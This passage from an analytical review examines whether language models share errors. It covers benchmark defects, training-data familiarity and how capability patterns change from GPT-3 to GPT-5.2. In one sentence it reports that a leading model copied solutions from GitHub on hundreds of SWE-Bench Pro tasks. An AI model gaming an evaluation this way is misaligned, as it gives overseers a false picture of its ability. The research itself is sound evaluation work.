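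Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty did not explain much of why similarity increases with accuracy. One possible explanation was that accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions, where all models might make the same mistake, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. This finding is useful evidence about the trend, but less useful for explaining why models make similar mistakes in the first place, since an easy question can also have a tempting wrong answer.

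They also found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The trend also seemed to extend to Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer design, so changing the architecture may not be enough to make models fail differently. This makes shared mistakes weaker evidence that two models work in the same way.

The multiple-choice studies and the coding study had different results for stronger models. Goel and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes were more alike, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models. The type of test may explain the difference. On a multiple-choice question, a weak model may guess almost at random, while stronger models choose the same tempting option. In code, weak models often make the same simple mistakes, such as using a method that is too slow, and stronger models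 avoid them. The coding study is better evidence for how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare on coding tasks.

### Could answer letters explain the pattern?

Some of the structure in multiple-choice results comes from models picking some letters more often than others. A model that usually picks A when unsure will get many questions right just because the answer is A. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by giving 24 models the same 500 questions four times, reordering the options so that the right answer had a different letter each time.

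Ali looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, after allowing for each model's overall skill. The largest pattern depended on which letter marked the right answer. When the right answer moved from B to C, for example, the models' results on that question became more like their results on questions whose answer had originally been C. Across the three new arrangements, the correlation with the letter's earlier pattern was 0.60 to 0.64, while the correlation with the question's own earlier pattern was between −0.06 and 0.16.

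Much of this came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered A 81% of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements, the remaining pattern was barely statistically significant.

This weakens the case for reading every pattern in multiple-choice results as shared knowledge or shared gaps. It doesn't overturn the two larger studies, because Ali measured which questions the models got right, not whether their wrong answers matched. One unusual model also couldn't, on its own, produce the high average agreement across all model pairs on Helm.

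The objection hardly applies to code, because a program has no answer letters for a model to prefer. But the way researchers run a test can also make failures overlap. Ali found that when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples, a single model's results on different questions became related. Prompts could have a similar effect in coding studies. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt style barely affected the overlap, but every prompt included the same problem statement, so confusing wording could still have caused some shared failures.

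Of the 276 possible pairs of models in Ali's data, the two with the most closely related results after allowing for skill were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair consists of successive releases of the same size from the same developer. This suggests that a model can inherit some of its predecessor's particular weaknesses, although Ali didn't test whether shared training data was responsible. GPT-4 was a much bigger change from GPT-3.5, so it may have inherited fewer of its weaknesses.

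### Whether mixing model families helps

If models from one family tend to fail together, combining different families should reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 open models from five families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and the researchers used a simple classifier to read those judgments from the models' internal activity.

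Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was small because correlation accounted for only about half of shared errors, and the rest were chance overlap. The share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, a much wider spread than the average difference between same-family and mixed pairs. Knowing that two models come from different families therefore does little to predict how often they will fail together.

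Choosing models by how they behave seems to help a little more. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models wrote their answers to open-ended questions, then used those differences to choose groups of five. On ten other benchmarks, none of them for coding, majority votes by these groups were wrong 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for groups of similar accuracy.

Mixing models helped most clearly on code. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, each of the twelve models achieved more of the possible gain from three-way votes when combined with other models than with copies of itself.

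## Whether shared difficulty shows a shared limitation

Two models can do badly on the same tasks because they share a weakness, or because the tasks are long, faulty or impossible under the test conditions. We can't tell which from scores alone, so the course results only weakly suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work alike, even though they are good evidence that the same projects stayed hardest for GPT-4.

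Savelka and colleagues gave their inference in a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. The projects that were hardest for GPT-3.5 were also hardest for GPT-4.
2. The difficulty came from the models, not from the tasks or the test conditions.
3. Systems that find the same tasks hard work in much the same way.
4. So GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work in much the same way, and the limitations that earlier studies found still apply to some extent.

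The first premise holds up well, both in the course and on LeetCode. The other two premises need more evidence than the course provides.

### The case for the inference

Some shared weaknesses are to be expected, because OpenAI built both models and their training data ends at about the same time. Related models tend to make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, features such as developer, size and accuracy explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in how much two models' errors agreed, depending on the dataset.

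The best direct evidence comes from *Embers of Autoregression* by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023). They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on a mechanical task with only one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found robust evidence of this effect. For example, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

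This is much stronger evidence of a shared way of working than two similar sets of scores. McCoy and colleagues predicted the weakness from how the models were trained, and decoding takes the same steps whether or not the message is likely. But their result doesn't show that the same weakness caused the failures in the Python course.

### Five possible causes

At least five things could make a task hard for both models. Each implies different results and can be detected with an intervention.

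| Cause | What it predicts | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs more steps | Success falls as tasks get longer, for people as well as models | Split the task, or supply correct intermediate results |
| The task has a defect | Sound solutions fail, and better models stop improving | Repair the task and run the same models again |
| A tool or file is missing | Models fail tasks that people with the tool or file find easy | Supply what is missing |
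| The models learned from similar data | Both do worse on unfamiliar material, or give the same familiar answer to an unfamiliar question | Keep the problem and change how familiar it is |
| The models share a method of working | Both make the same kinds of mistake, even with familiar material and complete instructions | Keep the task and change how the model is trained or reaches its answer |

Of the possible causes of shared difficulty, only similar data and a shared method are facts about the models themselves. If the projects were hard because of defects or missing tools, the second premise is false. If they were hard because they were long, the models do make the errors, but almost any other solver would too. More than one cause can also affect the same task.

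### Longer tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Steps | p = 0.90 | p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 86% |
| 20 | 12% | 54% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% |

The longest task is the hardest in both columns, as it would be for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. Length alone can therefore make the same tasks hard for two solvers, such as a student and a language model, even if they have nothing else in common.

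To check for this, researchers can give a model the steps one at a time. Savelka and colleagues did something similar with a few quiz questions. One question used two commands to replace parts of a sentence. GPT-4 correctly explained that a replacement command changes every match when they asked about one on its own, but when it worked through both commands, it claimed that the second changed only the first match.

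In another question, a function called "mystery" rearranged a list, and students had to say which of four proposed results was right. GPT-4 could identify the correct result when it considered the function in isolation, but it accepted all four results when given them together. The four checks don't depend on each other, so the simple formula doesn't fit this failure. GPT-4 seems to have become less accurate on each step when it had more material to process, which is a weakness of the model as well as an effect of length.

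Models can also fail the same long task in different ways. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics problem about nanoparticles held in place by light, which requires a long derivation. Without the derivation in the prompt, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 produced three incompatible sets of equations. One left out the stiffness of the light trap, another left out a shift in frequency, and the third doubled the stiffness. At least two of the three models passed when the prompt included the derivation. A table of passes and failures would show only that the problem was hard for all three.

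### Defects in the task

Hu and colleagues also provide the clearest example of defects making models look limited. They studied SciCode, a benchmark of research-level science problems that models solve by writing code. The best models of 2026 had all plateaued at around 60% of the subproblems. Experts reviewed the 65 test problems and found 263 defects, including 192 that could make the grader reject a correct solution. In one case, two sign conventions were equally valid, but the test accepted only one and the instructions didn't specify which.

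The researchers dropped one problem that they couldn't repair, fixed the rest and ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions. Scores on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. The share of complete problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%, because one faulty subproblem had been enough to make a model fail a whole problem.

The defects had also made the models look more alike. GPT-5.5 solved only two more complete problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on the original benchmark, but eight more on the repaired one. Most of these results come from single runs, so small gaps could be due to chance, but chance can't explain why every model scored so much higher after the repairs.

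Defects are especially common among tasks that strong models keep failing. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which are real bug fixes and feature requests. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these 138 in 64 runs, and the engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the instructions, so a working fix with a different name would fail. Even if none of the other 362 tasks had a defect, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%.

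OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 public tasks. Each of the eleven systems they tested then solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the remaining 642. Many of the 480 needed only small changes to their grading files, so 480 isn't an estimate of how many tasks were impossible.

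Dan and colleagues checked their changes to instructions by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write a program from the new instructions. A change counted only if that program passed the hidden tests. This is a good check because a passing program shows that a person can solve the task from the text alone, which failed model attempts cannot show, however many there are.

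Defects are much rarer in some benchmarks. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to build complete programs from written specifications. A language model then examined the failures in 744 attempts, one by each model at each of 186 tasks. In 29 attempts (3.9%), it attributed at least one failure to the task. Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts into successes, which is about 4% of the failed attempts, since the models failed about half the time.

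That figure is low partly because Ding and colleagues had already put the tasks through several rounds of review and repair, including the same kind of check. The judge could also err by missing defects that earlier rounds had missed, or by attributing a failure to the task when the model had overlooked a requirement.

The same 13 models did far worse on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark of this kind, where all but two scored near 10%. Ding and colleagues suspect that defects made many of its tasks effectively unsolvable. A shared failure on E2E-SWE is therefore much better evidence about the models than one on a benchmark that nobody has repaired.

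A question may be defective even if every model gives the same wrong answer to it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines a benchmark of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 160 of which all 37 models got wrong. On one of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The models may have shared a misconception, but an error in the answer key would produce the same result, and someone has to work out the right answer to tell which it was.

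Students can probably complete the projects in the Python course, since the autograder marks real students' work. But Savelka and colleagues sometimes cut instructions to fit the models' token limits, and they could have removed something important. The Excel task is the obvious one to check, because neither model ever improved on it. A programmer could check it by attempting the task with only the text the models received.

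### Missing tools and files

Missing tools made project 5 harder. In one data task, GPT-4 succeeded when it had sample records, which shows that a missing file had been its main obstacle. The study doesn't report the same test with GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 had failed even with the sample, the two models would have failed the original task for different reasons.

The software that runs a program can also make models appear to share a weakness. Hu and colleagues graded every SciCode solution with two sets of versions of the standard Python libraries for numerical work, and accepted it if it passed with either. Accepting either result gave each model 7 to 9 more passes out of 287 subproblems, and they were nearly the same subproblems for every model. With only one set, those subproblems would have counted as shared failures.

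Access to more material can also make tasks look easier than they are. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The list of tasks that are hard for a model can therefore change substantially without any change to the model.

### Similar training data

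Two models that learned from much the same text will tend to be weak on whatever that text rarely covers. Contamination, where the training text includes the test problems themselves, is the extreme case of performance depending on training text. To test whether familiarity has a broader effect, researchers can present the same problem in a less familiar form.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with the documentation in the prompt. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, about 2,000 for Brainfuck, the most common of the five, and 11 for Shakespeare.

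Unfamiliarity explains only part of the difficulty, because these languages are also deliberately awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, so a person would also find it much harder than Python. The results also don't closely follow the amount of available code. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged projects, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. A language that was new to the models but as convenient as Python would be a better test.

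Familiar material can also cause mistakes. One SciCode problem specifies an unusual form of an equation. Without extra background in the prompt, the three models from the nanoparticle problem all used the standard textbook form instead. Repeating the equations at the point where the models had to implement them led them to use the specified form. The three models come from different companies, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could easily share a mistake like this without it showing any special connection between them.

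Similar data can also produce similar weaknesses in models that work differently. If that is why the hard projects were hard, the second premise is true, but the third does not follow from it.

### A shared method of working

Comparing models trained by different methods is a better test of whether the training method causes a weakness. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it several of their earlier tasks and found that one weakness persisted while another became much smaller.

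The persistent weakness was a bias towards likely answers. When o1-preview decoded ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The five earlier models in the comparison showed the same bias.

The weakness on rare versions of common tasks shrank. When making an acronym from the second letter of each word, o1-preview scored 99.9%, compared with 100% when using the first letter, which is the common version. It still used far more text to reason about the rare version, and when some of the other tasks were made harder, it was less accurate on their rare versions than on their common ones.

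McCoy and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had still trained o1 extensively on predicting text, which would explain why the bias persisted. But the effects of the training data and the training method are hard to separate, because the data determines which messages are likely and the method determines how much that likelihood affects the answer.

Researchers can also change how a model reaches its answer without retraining it. Savelka and colleagues first told GPT-4 not to explain its quiz answers. When they instead asked for its reasoning, it corrected some of its mistakes on multi-step questions, so part of its weakness on those questions came from the prompt. They gave GPT-4 a similar instruction for the coding projects but do not report repeating the test there.

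### What two sets of failures contained

Most sets of failures have several of these causes. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from different developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 865 Python tasks. Each model attempted each task once, and all six failed the same 114 tasks. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected by chance for all six models.

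| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by all six | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1 | about 0 |
| MBPP (basic Python) | 378 | 2 | about 0 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 175 | 35 | about 2 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using software libraries) | 148 | 76 | about 21 |

To see whether complexity explained the failures, the researchers measured features of the reference solutions, such as their length and number of branches. On LiveCodeBench, more models failed the tasks with more complex solutions, but no single feature explained more than 32% of the variation. On the other three benchmarks, the link was weak and not statistically significant.

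On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and depth of nesting each explained about 14% to 15% of the variation. A link of that size would be clearly significant with 148 tasks, so the analysis probably used fewer, and the link may be more real than it appears. But complexity can't be the main reason that BigCodeBench-Hard was the hardest of the four benchmarks. Its reference solutions are about half as long as LiveCodeBench's, yet 51% of its tasks were failed by all six models, compared with 20% on LiveCodeBench.

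The researchers then read the programs for all 114 tasks and found four patterns, which often occurred together:

- **A flawed or incomplete method (67 tasks).** In a sales forecasting task, the models processed the data correctly but didn't allow for trends that change direction.
- **The wrong type of problem (45 tasks).** The models solved a more familiar problem than the one in the instructions.
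- **Formatting mistakes (42 tasks).** One contest problem required quotation marks around the answer, and the models left them out.
- **Unusual cases (29 tasks).** The models converted the files in a folder but ignored its subfolders.

The one HumanEval task that all six models failed shows how a familiar problem can mislead models. The task is to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair inside another, where characters can be skipped. All six models treated it as the standard exercise of checking that brackets balance, and answered "true" as soon as they found a closed pair after an unclosed bracket. That answer is wrong for the string "[[]" because the outer bracket never closes. Similar training data is a plausible cause. Restating the problem without brackets would test this explanation, because the problem would no longer resemble the standard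 exercise.

Many of the failures on BigCodeBench-Hard occurred because the instructions left details open, such as the column names in an output file, while the tests accepted only one choice. Sharifloo and colleagues don't report how many tasks were ambiguous in this way, so it's unclear how many of the 76 shared failures reflect a weakness in the models.

Llama 3.3 70B failed the most tasks on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it failed 101 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109. One task required going through every address in a range of network addresses. Claude left out two that programmers conventionally reserve, while Llama followed the instructions literally and passed.

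Sharifloo and colleagues suggest that stronger models sometimes fail strict tests because they add sensible assumptions. That is plausible, but a difference of eight tasks, with one attempt per task, could be partly luck. The address task also isn't clearly defective, since Claude did depart from the instructions.

GPT-4's quiz mistakes were just as mixed. Savelka and colleagues sorted its 67 wrong answers to questions containing code into five groups:

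| Reason for the wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question needed several steps of reasoning | 19 |
| GPT-4's answers were inconsistent | 14 |
| The question was open to another valid reading | 13 |
| GPT-4 followed what the code was meant to do, not what it did | 13 |
| GPT-4 was right at a higher temperature | 8 |

Failures on the ambiguous questions reflect flaws in the questions more than weaknesses in coding. In one, GPT-4 had to choose the command that would load a file into a table. It chose a command that loaded the table without storing it under a name, while the official answer also stored it. Savelka and colleagues thought the official answer was better but said they might have given a student the point for a similar explanation.

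Inconsistency is a real weakness, but it doesn't make a particular question reliably hard. Without the ambiguous questions and the 22 unstable answers, 32 of the 67 remain, just under half. These are the best candidates for showing a stable weakness in reasoning about code. Even this is uncertain, since the researchers described their explanations as hypotheses and gave only one for each question.

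These were quiz questions, while the claim about shared workings is based on coding projects. But they show why a project score can't be read as a measure of one limitation. The researchers found five kinds of mistake in the answers to 67 short questions, and they had to read the full answers, and sometimes try new prompts, to find them.

### Do the same hard tasks mean the same workings?

The third premise would be doubtful even if the models caused all the difficulty, because very different solvers can find the same tasks hard. On the older LeetCode problems, GPT-4 and people tended to do well on the same topics, but few would conclude from this that GPT-4 works like a person.

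Making similar kinds of mistakes doesn't show a shared limitation either. In *Tests as Prompt*, Cui (2025) gave 1,000 small web programming tasks to 19 models and sorted the errors into seven types. Every model in the error analysis made all seven, and Cui concluded that they shared inherent vulnerabilities. But the types were broad, such as using text that didn't match the tests or calling a service the wrong number of times. Many human programmers would probably make all seven too, given 1,000 tasks.

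In another, more informative experiment, Cui changed individual lines of the tests to accept the weaker models' choices of wording, software version or module. Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate rose from 10% to 79%. The models were given the original tests as their instructions, so the original failures were genuine, but most came from not following the instructions closely rather than from being unable to write a working program. Two models with the same low score on the original tests could have very different scores after this change.

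The answer also depends on what "workings" means. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work alike in the broad sense that both are Transformers that write text one token at a time, but that was known without any test scores. In a narrower sense, they work alike if they go through similar internal steps to solve a programming task. Savelka and colleagues had no evidence about those steps, and little can be inferred about them from the order of the projects.

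### What kind of limit a failure reveals

Whether the limitations in earlier studies still apply depends on what kind of limit each one was:

- **A limit of the set-up** disappears when the same model gets better conditions, as it did for GPT-4 with the large data file.
- **A limit of one model** remains under better conditions, but other models don't have it. The slow programs that Nogueira and colleagues found are an example, since the strongest models never wrote them.
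- **A limit of a whole kind of model** appears in models from many developers and survives changes in training, even though other solvers succeed. The bias towards likely answers is the best candidate here, since an ordinary program can decode any message in a simple cipher equally well.

The course study compares two models under one set of conditions, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. A comparison of more models can still be misleading if researchers chose the tasks because models fail them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models five times each on 100 software tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five runs. Every task had a reference solution that earned full marks, which makes defects in the tasks less likely. But the researchers selected tasks that were difficult for current models, so the results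 can show what those models can't yet do reliably, but not whether language models in general have a lasting limit.

A weakness can shrink considerably without disappearing. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 78% of the quiz questions without code and 60% of those with code, a gap of 18 percentage points. GPT-4 answered 91% and 81% correctly, a gap of 10 points. On true-or-false questions about code, GPT-4 still got only 13 of 23 right, hardly better than guessing. But on questions about what a piece of code would output, it got 86 of 110 right, compared with 53 for GPT-3.5. Code still made questions harder for GPT-4, as it had for GPT-3.5, but a teacher who relied on that finding to predict GPT-4's mistakes would often have been wrong.

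## Whether strengths and weaknesses keep their pattern across generations

A coding task's difficulty for GPT-3.5 was a good guide to its difficulty for GPT-4, but it is a much weaker guide to its difficulty for the models of 2026. Tasks tend to keep their order of difficulty from one model to the next, but that order can shift when developers change their training methods.

### Level and pattern

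A capability profile is a model's scores on different kinds of task. Its level is the average score, and its pattern is how far the score for each kind of task is above or below that average. Profile stability is how similar two models' patterns are, whatever their levels. It is carry-over measured by kind of task instead of by individual task.

A pattern can be stable between neighbouring models and still disappear over many generations. Suppose each model's pattern has a correlation of 0.9 with its predecessor's, and each generation adds changes unrelated to the earlier ones. The correlation with the first model is then 0.9ⁿ after n generations, which is 0.81 after two, 0.59 after five and 0.35 after ten. If some kinds of task are harder for every model, perhaps because they take more steps, the correlation would eventually stop falling. We can't tell whether it would by comparing only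 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Did the weakness on code fade?

The Python course study covers three generations of models, because Savelka and colleagues also gave its 530 quiz questions to text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model from before OpenAI's main advances in code.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without code (of 172) | 92 (53%) | 134 (78%) | 157 (91%) |
| Right answers with code (of 358) | 107 (30%) | 213 (60%) | 291 (81%) |
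| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Error rate with code ÷ error rate without | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The weakness on code more than halved in percentage points, hardly changed in log-odds, and grew as a ratio of error rates.

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. GPT-4's odds were 157/15, or about 10.5, without code and 291/67, or about 4.3, with code. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are 2.35 and 1.47, a gap of 0.88. Log-odds adjust for the way percentages bunch up near 100, so a rise from 50% to 73% is about the same size as a rise from 95% to 98%.

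Log-odds also fit the item response formula. If all tasks have a discrimination of 1, a model's log-odds of solving a task equal its ability minus the task's difficulty (θ − b). The log-odds gap between two tasks is then the same for every model, even when the gap in percentage points shrinks.

Percentage points are the right scale for measuring how many more mistakes GPT-4 makes when a question contains code, and by that measure the weakness faded. Log-odds are better for judging whether code still makes a question harder relative to others, and on that scale the difference changed little. Questions containing code also made up a growing share of wrong answers, from 76% of GPT-3's to 82% of GPT-4's.

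The log-odds gap may be less steady than it looks. GPT-4 got only 15 questions without code wrong, so the 95% interval for its gap runs from about 0.3 to 1.5. Savelka and colleagues also noted that the questions with code may simply have been harder.

### Ten types of question

Savelka and colleagues sorted the questions into ten types, and on this finer breakdown the pattern changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 but hardly at all between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model had kept its predecessor's pattern exactly, its log-odds of a correct answer would have risen by the same amount on every type. The table compares the actual results with those predicted by a uniform rise of 1.27 for GPT-3.5 and 1.15 for GPT-4, the values that reproduce each model's actual total.

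| Question type | Questions | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5, predicted | GPT-3.5, actual | GPT-4, predicted | GPT-4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code: true or false | 25 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| No code: pick the true or false statement | 44 | 12 | 25 | 27 | 37 | 35 |
| No code: finish the statement | 56 | 42 | 51 | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| No code: other | 47 | 25 | 38 | 37 | 43 | 43 |
| Code: true or false | 23 | 12 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
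| Code: pick the true or false statement | 26 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Code: give the output | 110 | 28 | 60 | 53 | 82 | 86 |
| Code: fill in the blanks | 13 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Code: finish the statement | 27 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| Code: other | 159 | 42 | 89 | 106 | 137 | 139 |

The predictions for GPT-4 are off by at most four questions, while those for GPT-3.5 are off by as many as 17. If the pattern had stayed the same, mismatches as large as those for GPT-3.5 would have only about a 3% chance of occurring, according to a standard test. The rank correlation across the types is 0.35 between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 0.98 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 0.30 between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

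Training on code probably caused much of the earlier change. Savelka and colleagues attribute the improvement to code-davinci-002, the code model that OpenAI built GPT-3.5 on. GPT-3.5 did better than predicted at filling in and finishing code, and worse than predicted at judging whether statements about code were true.

Guessing accounts for some of the difference, though. GPT-3 got about half of the true-or-false questions right, as random guessing would, so those scores are little evidence of its strengths. Without the two true-or-false types, the correlation between its scores and GPT-3.5's rises from 0.35 to about 0.57. Both figures are rough estimates because there are so few question types.

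At least one strength lasted through all three generations. The models scored 59%, 86% and 97% on questions that asked them to finish a statement or fill in a blank, compared with 33%, 61% and 82% on the rest. Savelka and colleagues had expected this, because GPT models learn mainly by completing text.

### Following failures from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

The longest comparison comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*. Their tool, ProbeLLM, searches for questions that a given model gets wrong:

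1. It starts from benchmark questions that the model has failed.
2. Another language model writes a new question, either on a fresh topic or as a small variation on an earlier one. It can run Python and search the web to work out the right answer.
3. The tool puts the question to the model under test and records whether it fails.
4. It then chooses which question to build on next, favouring those whose follow-ups have often caused failures and those it has rarely tried.
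5. After 100 new questions per benchmark, it groups failures with similar questions and similar mistakes. Each group, or cluster, should correspond to one recurring weakness.

The choice in the fourth step uses the score

E/N + β√(log N_parent / N),

where N is the number of follow-ups the tool has tried from a question, E is how many of them the model failed, and N_parent is the same count as N for the question one level up. A larger β makes the tool explore more.

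Huang and colleagues ran the search on four OpenAI models, starting from a general knowledge test (MMLU), a language test (SuperGLUE), basic Python tasks (MBPP) and a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | TruthfulQA | Average error | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 76% | 78% | 80% | 67% | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 71% | 57% | 65% | 57% | 63% | 10 |
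| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31% | 42% | 22% | 47% | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 27% | 21% | 25% | 41% | 29% | 5 |

The tool searches for each model's weak spots, so each model gets different questions and these error rates are not comparable to ordinary benchmark scores. Suppose a model fails half the questions on one narrow topic and 2% of everything else. If that topic makes up 1% of an ordinary test, the model's error rate is about 2.5%. A search with 60 of its 100 questions on that topic would report about 31%. GPT-5.2 could therefore make very few mistakes in normal use despite its 29% error rate here.

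Faulty questions can also make up a larger share of a strong model's failures. In a human check, about 6% of the sampled questions had a wrong reference answer. These errors could account for around a fifth of GPT-5.2's failures but less than a tenth of GPT-3.5's.

The apparent reversal of the pattern depends on which model writes the questions. In the table, GPT-3.5 did worst on questions derived from Python tasks and best on those from TruthfulQA, while GPT-5.2 did worst on those from TruthfulQA. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 failed 43% of those from Python tasks and 28% of those from TruthfulQA.

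The fall from 16 clusters to 5 is also weak evidence that whole kinds of weakness disappeared. A model with fewer failures tends to produce fewer clusters, and GPT-5.2 had ten clusters when either of two other models wrote the questions. The error rate for Mistral's models fell from 81% to 57% between 2023 and 2025, but the number of clusters was 16 in both years.

Huang and colleagues mapped the failures of successive models and found that several versions shared some clusters of failures, while other clusters appeared in only one version. They describe the remaining weaknesses as increasingly confined to specialised science. One cluster found only in GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of how certain molecules respond to magnetic fields. They do not list the weaknesses that lasted or say which of them involved code, so the study can't show whether GPT-3.5's coding weaknesses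 survived.

### Old tests became easy and new ones were hard again

Later models solved nearly all of HumanEval, including most of the tasks that had been hard for GPT-3.5. In 2023, OpenAI reported scores of 48% for GPT-3.5 and 67% for GPT-4. Its *simple evals* page, which reports tests run with different prompts, lists 88% for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, 91% for GPT-4o a month later and 94.5% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. At its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini reached 99.3%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding, puts leading models at or above 95% and attributes most of the remaining errors to faults in the benchmark.

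A model can score above 90% on HumanEval and still fail most of the harder problems elsewhere. GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.8% on HumanEval. In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested it and five other models on 1,651 problems from two programming contest sites, with five attempts per problem in each of five languages. They sorted the problems into four levels by the length and complexity of human-written Python solutions. The table shows the average pass rate for four of the six models.

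| Model | Level 0 (796 problems) | Level 1 (520) | Level 2 (261) | Level 3 (74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 51% | 31% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 31% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 51% | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 46% | 14% | 4% | 6% |

The four models differ greatly in overall performance, but the gap in log-odds of success between the easiest and hardest problems is similar for all of them, at 2.6 to 3.0. Nogueira and colleagues did not use model failures to choose the problems or set the difficulty levels, so selection doesn't explain the gap. Because the levels measure how complicated a solution is, the result is good evidence that complicated programs stay harder than simple ones, but weak evidence about anything more specific.

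Scores on longer software tasks have risen, as they did on HumanEval. According to *Vibe Coding*, GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the original SWE-bench in October 2023, while Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of the SWE-bench Verified subset in June 2026. On E2E-SWE, which requires building whole programs from scratch, Ding and colleagues report 45.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 36.7%, so scores can change a lot between neighbouring versions.

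### Later results on contests and courses

On LeetCode, models still do best on problems labeled easy and worst on those labeled hard, as GPT-3.5 did, but they now solve many of the hard ones. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 one attempt at each of 450 problems. The table shows the models' Python results beside OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4.

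| LeetCode label | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Medium | 26% | 71% | 77% | 87% | 89% |
| Hard | 7% | 47% | 55% | 65% | 80% |

The two studies used different problems, and Zhang and Kothari chose theirs at random without limiting them to recent ones, so contamination may have raised the newer scores. But it is unlikely to have created the order of scores by difficulty. The difficulty labels also predicted which problems the models failed most often. Of the 32 problems with the most failures, 26 were hard and six were medium.

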